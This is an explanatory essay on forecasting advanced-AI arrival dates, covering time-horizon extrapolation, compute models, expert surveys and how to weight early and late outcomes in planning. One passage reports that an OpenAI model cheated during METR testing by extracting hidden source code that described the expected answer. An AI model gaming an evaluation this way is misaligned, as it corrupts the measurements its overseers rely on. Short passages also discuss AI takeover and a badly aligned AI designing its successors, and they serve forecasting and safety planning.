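# How to weight distant outcomes when forecasting and planning for advanced AI

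## Three ways a distant outcome can be given weight

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a given milestone. Forecasters have made timelines for many milestones, including a system that could do nearly any remote job, a system that matches top human experts at almost every mental task, and automated AI R&D, where AI systems do all the work of AI research and development. Governments, charitable funders and people choosing a career use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for, and how soon.

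Probability distributions over the arrival date of advanced AI tend to be wide. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, gives a median date of 2038 for "transformative AI" and a credible range of 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

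Someone who plans by a distribution like Ord's has to take seriously that advanced AI could arrive in two years or in twenty, and the two call for different preparations. For the earlier date, a funder might pay for safety tests on the models that companies sell today. For the later one, it might pay to train students who will hold senior posts in the 2040s. How much the later date should count relative to the earlier one depends on how likely each is, how much the outcome at each matters, and how far present effort can change that outcome. People often treat these three questions as one, which causes much of the confusion about timelines.

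### Reading a distribution over dates

A hypothetical forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, gives a 10% probability to each entry in this list of arrival dates for automated AI R&D: 2028, 2029, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2038, 2043, 2052 and 2080. The year 2029 appears twice, so it gets 20%. Real forecasters draw smooth curves, but ten entries are enough to compute the usual summary numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Value for the ten dates |
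|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most likely year | 2029 |
| Median | The date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened | 2034, midway between the fifth and sixth dates |
| Mean | The average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability | About 2040 |
| 80% interval | The range that leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% | 2029 to 2052 |
| Survival probability | The chance that the event has not yet happened by a given date | 40% at the end of 2035 |
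| Tail | The probability left for dates far later than the median | 20% after 2050 |

The mode and the mean describe the same beliefs but lie eleven years apart because the distribution is lopsided. Arrival cannot come earlier than today, but it can come very late. Moving the last date from 2080 to 2180 raises the mean to about 2050 while the mode and the median stay the same. If the forecaster puts 10% on "never", the mean has no finite value, but the median and the survival probability still do.

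For anyone starting slow work, the most important number is the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before the work pays off. Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. A book takes roughly five years to write, publish and reach readers, so by Ord's estimate a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would have had if AI were no concern.

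Mixing up the mode and the median has already caused public confusion. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the whole team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. But lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

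Some newspapers later compared the 2027 mode with a new median, as if 2027 had been the old median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them. According to the group, Kokotajlo's median for human-expert-level AI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Starting from the 2027 mode overstates that delay by a year. The group has also moved forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it moved its dates for automated coding more than a year earlier.

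### Two meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. A forecast horizon is the time between today and the event, so someone in late 2026 who asks about 2046 has a forecast horizon of twenty years. The task time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what an AI model can do now. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

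To find an AI model's task time horizon, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model itself usually works several times faster than the human. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row does not amount to completing a thousand-hour task.

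Time horizons are a rough measure. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

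The two horizons are easy to confuse because forecasters use one to estimate the other. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, extended its trend line to the point where AI could do tasks that take a human a month, or 167 hours of work. Going from 5 hours to 167 is about five doublings. These take nearly three years at seven months per doubling, the slow end of METR's long-run estimate, or twenty months at the four months per doubling given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

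Turning this trend into a date for automated AI R&D takes two further guesses. The first is the trend's future shape. METR notes that changing a single growth setting in the AI Futures Project's model moves the arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The second is how long a task an AI would have to manage for the milestone to count as reached. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, records Ord's view that nobody knows this for artificial general intelligence, even if the trend continues perfectly.

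*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. This is one reason to doubt that performance on coding tasks, however long, can be converted directly into a date for automating research.

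### Probability, value and leverage

The probability weight of a period is how likely the forecaster thinks the event is to happen in that period. For the invented forecaster, three of the ten dates fall by the end of 2029, so the period up to then has a weight of 30% and the later period has 70%.

Value weight is how much an outcome in a given period matters. Discounting later benefits at a yearly rate gives more weight to early arrival of advanced AI, but value weight can also vary for other reasons. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two authors' separate estimates of how well the future would go if humanity avoided a takeover by AI. Both authors got the best result for automated AI R&D arriving around 2035. They rated that future 30 to 50% more valuable than one with arrival in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it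 easier for a handful of people to seize power. They rated it 55 to 90% more valuable than one with arrival in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. Both authors treat these numbers as tentative and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

Leverage is how much an effort made now would change the outcome if the event came in a given period. It depends heavily on who makes the effort. A safety researcher who can start tomorrow may do the most good if advanced AI comes soon, when few other people are working on the problem. Someone founding a new academic field can do very little by 2028 but perhaps a great deal by 2040.

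Forethought's note uses "leverage" more broadly, to mean the effect of the effort multiplied by the value of what it affects. Multiplying a leverage figure from that note by value would count value twice.

### Putting the weights together

Suppose a safety team's work would do three times as much good if automated AI R&D arrived by the end of 2029 as it would if arrival came later. Leave value aside for a moment by treating the two outcomes as equally important. The team's work is then worth

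- 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for early arrival, and
- 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for late arrival.

Dividing each product by the total, 1.6, gives planning weights of about 56% early and 44% late. The general rule is to multiply probability, value and leverage for each period, then divide each product by their sum. The team's forecast is still 30% early and 70% late, so it should still be surprised if AI R&D is fully automated by 2029.

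Putting the value of each outcome back into the calculation can reverse the result. If the team thinks a late outcome matters 1.5 times as much as an early one, the late figure rises from 0.7 to 1.05, and the planning weights become 46% early and 54% late. That multiplier is the top of Forethought's range for 2035 compared with 2027.

Levin, writing in the newsletter Multiplier, did a similar calculation with rougher inputs. He began with one researcher's rough estimate of decision importance, the share of all consequential decisions about AI that people will make in each period. The estimate was 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. To reflect leverage, he multiplied the share before 2029 by three and the share after 2036 by one third. The resulting weights were 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the years after 2036 went from the largest share to the smallest. Levin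 says his multipliers could be entirely wrong. He calls the result the "DIAL distribution" (decision importance, adjusted for leverage), and the separate name makes it harder to mistake for a forecast.

That precaution is worth copying. Suppose the safety team tells a journalist that there is a 56% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2029. A second organisation reads this, believes its own work is also three times as effective if automation arrives early, and applies the multiplier again. Its planning weight on early arrival becomes 79%, though the original forecast was 30%. A third organisation, whose work is equally useful whenever automation arrives, should put 30% on early arrival but will put 56% on it. Neither can correct the error without knowing the team's multiplier.

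A planning weight also fails as a prediction. If the team's probabilities are sound, about thirty of every hundred events it reports at 56% in this way will happen. Critics would be right to call the team badly calibrated, even though its actual beliefs were sound. Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss the forecasters who named it and the wider community around them. He expects some of this in 2027 because so many media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a sharp prediction.

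The same distinction explains much of the public argument about AI. Enthusiasts and people worried about catastrophe talk about the next few years, while more conservative voices say ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord points out that both can be right, because the first group is mostly saying that early arrival has a decent chance and would matter enormously, while the second is talking only about likelihood. He holds both views himself. His median arrival date is 2038, but in an interview recorded in July 2026 he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, as Wiblin reports.

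In the safety team's case, the sceptic cites the probabilities (70% late, 30% early) and the enthusiast cites the planning weights (0.9 early, 0.7 late), so they don't yet disagree. They would disagree about the evidence if the enthusiast claimed that early arrival is more likely. They may also disagree about the multiplier, which is how many times more effective effort is if arrival is early. If the two outcomes have equal value, early arrival deserves the larger planning weight only if the multiplier is above 2.33 (0.7 divided by 0.3). Someone who thinks it is two gets weights of 0.6 for early and 0.7 for late, and should lean towards late arrival even with the same forecast.

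## Choosing which event to date, and under what conditions

The safety team in the last section gave automated AI R&D a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. With the same beliefs, it could have reported 60% or 5% for a different milestone. A forecaster therefore has to decide what counts as the milestone before estimating when it will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The same panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming AGI comes before 2100. People might call either event "the arrival of advanced AI".

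### What each forecaster is dating

The AI Futures Project estimates dates for a series of milestones, most of them inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

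On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, users predict the date of the "first general AI system". The criteria, as Longterm Wiki reproduces them, include general robotic capabilities and a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose the system as a machine.

| Event | What has to be true | Most recent dates |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (August 2026) |
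| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would sooner have only AI researchers than the world's best humans without AI | "Likely" in 2027 (November 2026) |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes the conversation test and has robotic skills, among other criteria | Median February 2033 (September 2026) |
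| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it comes before 2100 (April–May 2026) |

The Metaculus date comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the same question and August 2028 for a companion question about "weakly general AI". The companion question has an easier test.

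AI Futures defines its coding and research milestones by a choice that no company will face in so pure a form. A company can pass the automated-coder test while its human engineers still do useful work, as long as losing them would hurt less than losing the AI. To date the event, the forecasters therefore need something they can measure. The AI Futures Project's preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that

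- uplift was 2x,
- the amount above 1x doubled every five months, and
- the company would have an automated coder at about 20x.

The amount above 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32x, the median in the group's fuller model, adds less than four months. The November forecast implies an even earlier date, because coding is part of AI research and a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would also have an automated coder by then.

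The Metaculus criteria don't match any of this. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that they are too hard in one respect and too easy in another. They include robotics, which currently lags behind other AI skills, so a system could do remote office work or help with science years before it qualified. But they don't require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so one might qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

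The rules for settling the question also affect the date. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day someone first describes the system in public, so a developer that kept its system private for a year would make the recorded date a year late.

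These differences explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only AI that customers can buy, and only once most of its panel agrees that AGI exists, so it would not count AI that a company used in secret to automate all of its research. But AI Futures requires more ability, since an AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would also beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the work. If TED-AI existed before 2028, it would need only a commercial release, a low enough price and the panel's agreement to meet the institute's definition of AGI. Those steps are unlikely to take two decades.

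So the two groups probably do disagree about the future, or did in the spring. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. They call that estimate the biggest single influence on their new dates. People who take the estimate seriously still give different dates. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

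In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November 2026, Naam argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI contradict the early dates. He found that the length of real research tasks AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

Part of this dispute is about which event to date. AI could complete month-long benchmark tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, years before it could complete month-long projects at OpenAI. A company would be unlikely to replace its scientists with a system that did well only on the benchmark, so Naam's data are directly relevant to the Superhuman AI Researcher. But the two sides are partly describing different companies, because METR's estimate concerns Anthropic and Naam uses little or no data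 from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

### Removing the "if" from a forecast

The institute asked its panelists how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if it did come by then, in which year. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Anyone who reports 2050 as the experts' median date has dropped the 80%. The chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that it comes before 2100 at all, multiplied by the chance that it comes by that year if so:

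- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional probability is 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so if it rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median falls around 2057. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100 or never, and a system that most of the panel refuses to call AGI.

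These products are approximate, because the median of a group's products can differ from the product of its medians. Three invented panelists show how.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 is 30%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. To get an exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers and then take the median.

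The AI Futures forecasts carry a different condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project explained that its dates hold only if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had been unclear about this before, because its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, while some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. By November the condition was "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

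This mattered in practice in 2026. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Even a pause of a few weeks breaks the August condition if it is read literally, though it would barely move the date. A long industry-wide pause, which Lifland and colleagues are calling for, would also break the November condition that their forecast assumes.

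To get an unconditional forecast, someone has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how far it would delay the event. It is tempting to treat that as one more multiplication, but a slowdown is more likely when AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that companies could build a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody held back. If they could, she gives 40% to a slowdown that delays it past 2027. If they couldn't, she gives only 5% to a slowdown, because fewer people would be frightened. Her figures are then

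- Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
- slowdown of either kind: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 26%

Multiplying 60% by the 74% chance of no slowdown would have given her 44%, which is too high. The right multiplier is 49% (36 divided by 74), the chance of a 2027 arrival *given* that no slowdown happens. It is lower than 60% because the absence of a slowdown is a sign that AI was not advancing so fast.

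Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal one. The 49% is the probability that the AI arrived if we look back and see no slowdown, while the 60% is the probability that it would arrive if we made sure there was none. AI Futures' wording in August, "as fast as is technically feasible", suggests the causal reading.

A student choosing a degree needs the 36% figure because she has no control over AI companies, while an official deciding whether to impose a pause needs the 60% figure because that is the risk the pause would remove. If the student plans by AI Futures' dates without adjusting them, she is planning for faster AI progress than she should expect. How much faster depends on the odds of a serious slowdown, which AI Futures chose not to estimate.

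### When the capability date is the wrong date

Even an unconditional date for the right milestone may not be the date a planner needs. thezvi lists several other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until an AI takeover is visible, until everyone is dead, and until the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer make a practical difference.

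The point of no return, after which people can no longer influence the outcome, can come before anyone builds advanced AI. For example, governments or companies might commit to a race so firmly that nobody can stop it, long before the AI exists. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun.

Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to build a Superhuman AI Researcher whose goals match the company's. If a company used a badly aligned one to design its successors, they say, humanity would be in an extremely bad position. On their view, anyone who wants to influence those successors should plan around the day the company hands its research over to AI, which could be long before the world notices an AI takeover.

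A planner also has to allow for the time the work takes. Suppose that rules on automated coding must be in force a year before the automated coder arrives, and that drafting and passing them takes two years. If work starts in January 2027, the rules will be ready in January 2029, which is in time only if the automated coder arrives after January 2030. Halstead gives a 60% chance that it arrives by then, assuming full speed. So on his forecast the rules would probably come too late, although a planner who looked only at the 2030 date might think there was a year to spare.

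Other considerations favour a later date. In Multiplier, Levin argues that the default target should be "when the most important decisions will get made", and that these decisions are spread over many years. Some have probably been made already, and others will come just before or after AI becomes capable of causing human extinction. If humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, protect or expand civilisation, and Levin counts those choices among the most important.

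Levin quotes estimates from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that put half of decision importance after about the end of 2034, nearly four years after Greenblatt's median date for fully automated AI R&D. Levin vaguely remembers the philosopher Will MacAskill suggesting timelines to "the crucial year", but thinks the important decisions could take much more or much less than a year.

The point of no return and decision importance are compatible, but they suit different kinds of work. Someone trying to prevent an AI takeover has to finish before the point of no return, but someone designing institutions for a world that already has advanced AI can contribute afterwards if humans are still in charge. An estimate of decision importance in the 2040s should include the chance that humans will have lost control by then, so that it doesn't count decisions nobody will be able to make.

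### Testing a target

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions. Much of the post goes into turning Anthropic's phrase "powerful AI" into something that events could prove true or false. A planner can put any target through a similar check by answering four questions:

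1. Could someone who doubts the forecast check afterwards whether the event happened?
2. Does the date allow for pauses, laws and treaties, or assume there will be none?
3. Who must have the system, and how would the planner find out?
4. Would the planner do anything differently if the date moved by five years?

"AGI by 2035" is too vague to forecast until someone specifies which definition of AGI they mean. The institute's definition is easy to check because a panel vote settles whether AGI has arrived. But it suits a team working inside AI companies poorly, because the companies might have automated their research long before the panel voted. The Superhuman AI Researcher is much more relevant to such a team, but an outsider can't easily check whether a company would prefer to fire its scientists.

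The safety team from the last section could date the point when an AI company lets AI systems choose and run its research projects without a person approving them. Staff or outside auditors could confirm this from the company's records. The team should date the event at the pace it expects, including any pauses. If it needs six months to persuade companies to adopt its methods, it should then move every date six months earlier. If it gives this event the same 30% chance of happening by the end of 2029, it has a 30% chance of running out of time by the middle of 2029.

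## Building a probability distribution that covers distant decades

The safety team gives its event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2029. How it spreads the other 70% over later years matters, because a team that expects to finish by 2033 should plan very differently from one that may still be working in 2055. Forecasters estimate those later years in four main ways: extending the trend in task time horizons, modeling the growth of computing power and algorithms, assuming a fixed chance each year, or surveying experts. The results differ most after 2040 because each method makes a different assumption about how long present trends will last.

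### Extending the time-horizon trend

In spring 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a task time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose a company can fully automate its research once an AI completes tasks that take a person a work-year, about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Counting from March 2026, seven doublings take

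- 21 months at three months each, ending in December 2027,
- 28 months at four months each, ending in July 2028, or
- 49 months at seven months each, ending in April 2030.

The fastest and slowest speeds give dates four months apart after one doubling and 28 months apart after seven. The gap grows in proportion to the number of doublings, so a longer target makes the date both later and less certain.

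| Target length | Doublings from 16 hours | Months at 3 per doubling | Months at 4 | Months at 7 | Gap between fastest and slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 7.0 | 21 | 28 | 49 | 28 |
| 20,000 hours (ten work-years) | 10.3 | 31 | 41 | 72 | 41 |
| 200,000 hours (a hundred work-years) | 13.6 | 41 | 54 | 95 | 54 |

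Even at the slowest doubling rate, the trend reaches a hundred work-years in early 2034, so anyone who relies on this method alone will put almost no probability on the 2040s. For the trend to reach one work-year in 2045, each doubling would have to take about 33 months, more than four times METR's long-run figure. A forecaster who wants to give the 2040s any weight therefore has to consider how the trend could break or how it could be measuring the wrong thing.

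Even large errors in measuring the starting time horizon do little to extend a forecast into distant decades. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in the spring. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

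METR has since added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work-week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach the work-year target in May 2028, close to the July 2028 date above.

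Some measurement problems are harder to express in doublings. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A horizon that counts such runs as successes doesn't measure how long a task the model can do without cheating. Even with the longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

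**The doubling time may change.** *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies are using a sizable fraction of their compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies can increase that fraction very quickly while it is small, but not for long after it becomes large. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

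The uneven steps that Fithian found are another reason to be cautious about extrapolating the past trend. As a model's horizon grows from 2 minutes to 30, a small gain in ability adds a lot to the measured horizon, so a line fitted across the years when models passed through that range could overstate how fast they will get through harder tasks.

AI could also shorten the doubling times by speeding up its own development. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. The interval around that estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according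 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

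Small changes in the doubling time from one doubling to the next matter a great deal over a long forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months and fourteen take 31. Even an unlimited number would take no more than 40 months, so the forecast date depends little on how many doublings are needed. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, seven take 38 months and fourteen take 112, or more than nine years. This is why, as METR pointed out, one growth setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

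**The trend may measure the wrong skills.** Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and harder where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours requires nearly 13 doublings. That would take a little over four years if task length doubled every four months, but about 13 years, until late 2039, if it doubled once a year on real tasks.

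How fast the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete is growing depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the company's agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the October rate on the longer tasks is higher than the March rate on the shorter ones, the task length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds far slower growth at an 80% success rate. His measure is the better guide if automating research requires reliability, but the lower success rates matter more if companies can run many attempts and keep the good ones.

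OpenAI also reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A company can't fully automate its research until AI is good enough at every necessary skill, so forecasts based on the trend in average performance can be much too early.

### Modelling compute and algorithms

Some forecasters model the causes of the trend. They combine the computing power used to train AI with algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, and estimate how much of it the milestone needs. The AI Futures Project says in its August update that its original model used task time horizons to set the effective compute required for an automated coder.

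The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. Ord argues that the early growth came partly from companies spending more money and redirecting existing chips towards AI. Neither can continue indefinitely, and new chip factories take years to build. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expects growth in both compute and human labour to slow, and says this partly spreads the uncertainty in the right tail over more years.

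A made-up example shows how slower compute growth stretches the distribution over more years. A forecaster believes the milestone needs between one and ten more tenfold increases in effective compute after the end of 2026, and she gives each whole number a 10% probability. She expects one tenfold increase a year until the end of 2030, and one every three years after that.

| Tenfold increases needed | Arrival (end of year) | Chance of arrival by then |
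|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2027 to 2030 | 10% to 40% |
| 5 | 2033 | 50% |
| 6 | 2036 | 60% |
| 8 | 2042 | 80% |
| 10 | 2048 | 100% |

She spreads her probability evenly over the possible values of the requirement, but her dates cluster before 2030 and thin out afterwards. If she assumed growth never slowed, all ten dates would fall by the end of 2036. Nearly all the probability she gives to the 2040s comes from her guess about when companies will run short of money, chips and power, and people outside AI research may know more about that than AI researchers do.

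### A constant chance each year

A forecaster who distrusts every trend can ask how often comparable breakthroughs have happened and turn the answer into a fixed yearly chance. If the chance is 5% a year, the probability that the event has not happened after *n* years is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that it *has* happened is

- 40% after 10 years (1 − 0.95¹⁰),
- 64% after 20 years, and
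- 79% after 30 years.

The median is 13.5 years away, and more than a fifth of the probability lies beyond 30 years. This is a much heavier tail than any extrapolation gives.

The method also has the odd implication that even if ten years pass without the event, the chance for the next ten is still 40%, because the rate is fixed. A real forecaster is unsure of the rate and should lower her estimate as years pass without the event. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, an average of 6%. Twenty years without the event are far more probable under the 2% rate, so after them she should be about 85% confident in that rate, and her chance for the following year falls to about 3%. Her uncertainty also makes her give more probability to distant dates from the start. She gives 18% to arrival more than 50 years away, while someone certain of a 6% rate gives 5%.

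Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 behaves similarly, although he didn't build it this way. Ord's essay for Forethought divides it by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% later. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, 72% of the probability remains, so the chance of arrival in the next term is 35 ÷ 72, or about 49%, which is about 15% a year. If it still hasn't arrived by January 2033, the yearly chance for the following term drops to about 10%. Because Kokotajlo leaves at least 10% for after 2050, the yearly chance can't average more than about 6% between 2037 and 2050. On these numbers, if the early 2030s pass without advanced AI, he should conclude that something was wrong with his reasons for expecting it soon.

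### Asking experts

Surveys give the most weight to distant years. By the spring figures worked out in the last section, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel leaves about a 60% chance that AGI will arrive after 2050 or never.

Ord describes surveys by Grace and colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 80% intervals of the combined forecasts ran from years to centuries. Ord also cites the research group Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. In every estimate, the dates by which it had a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving were at least 50 years apart.

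These figures go out of date quickly. Grace and colleagues' timelines became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five, according to a graph that Ord takes from 80,000 Hours. Much of the probability that people gave to the 2050s in 2020 had therefore moved to earlier dates by the middle of the decade. A planner should use the most recent survey she can find and shouldn't treat the tail of an old one as settled.

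A survey's combined forecast can also be wide because respondents disagree, even if each one's forecast is narrow. If half a panel is certain of 2028 and the other half is certain of 2045, the combined forecast spans 17 years even though nobody on the panel is unsure. Ord says that individual forecasts varied wildly among Grace and colleagues' respondents.

### Why the distributions lean to the right

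Most of these methods multiply uncertain numbers. For example, the time until AI reaches a work-year horizon is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each takes, and a forecaster may be wrong about both. She might think that 3.5, 7 or 14 doublings are equally likely to be needed, and that each will take 3, 6 or 12 months.

| | 3 months each | 6 months each | 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
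| 3.5 doublings | 10.5 months | 21 | 42 |
| 7 doublings | 21 | 42 | 84 |
| 14 doublings | 42 | 84 | 168 |

The median wait is 42 months. If both factors turn out to be half her central guess, the event comes 31.5 months sooner, but if both are double, it comes 126 months later, so errors of the same ratio can shift the date by very different amounts of time.

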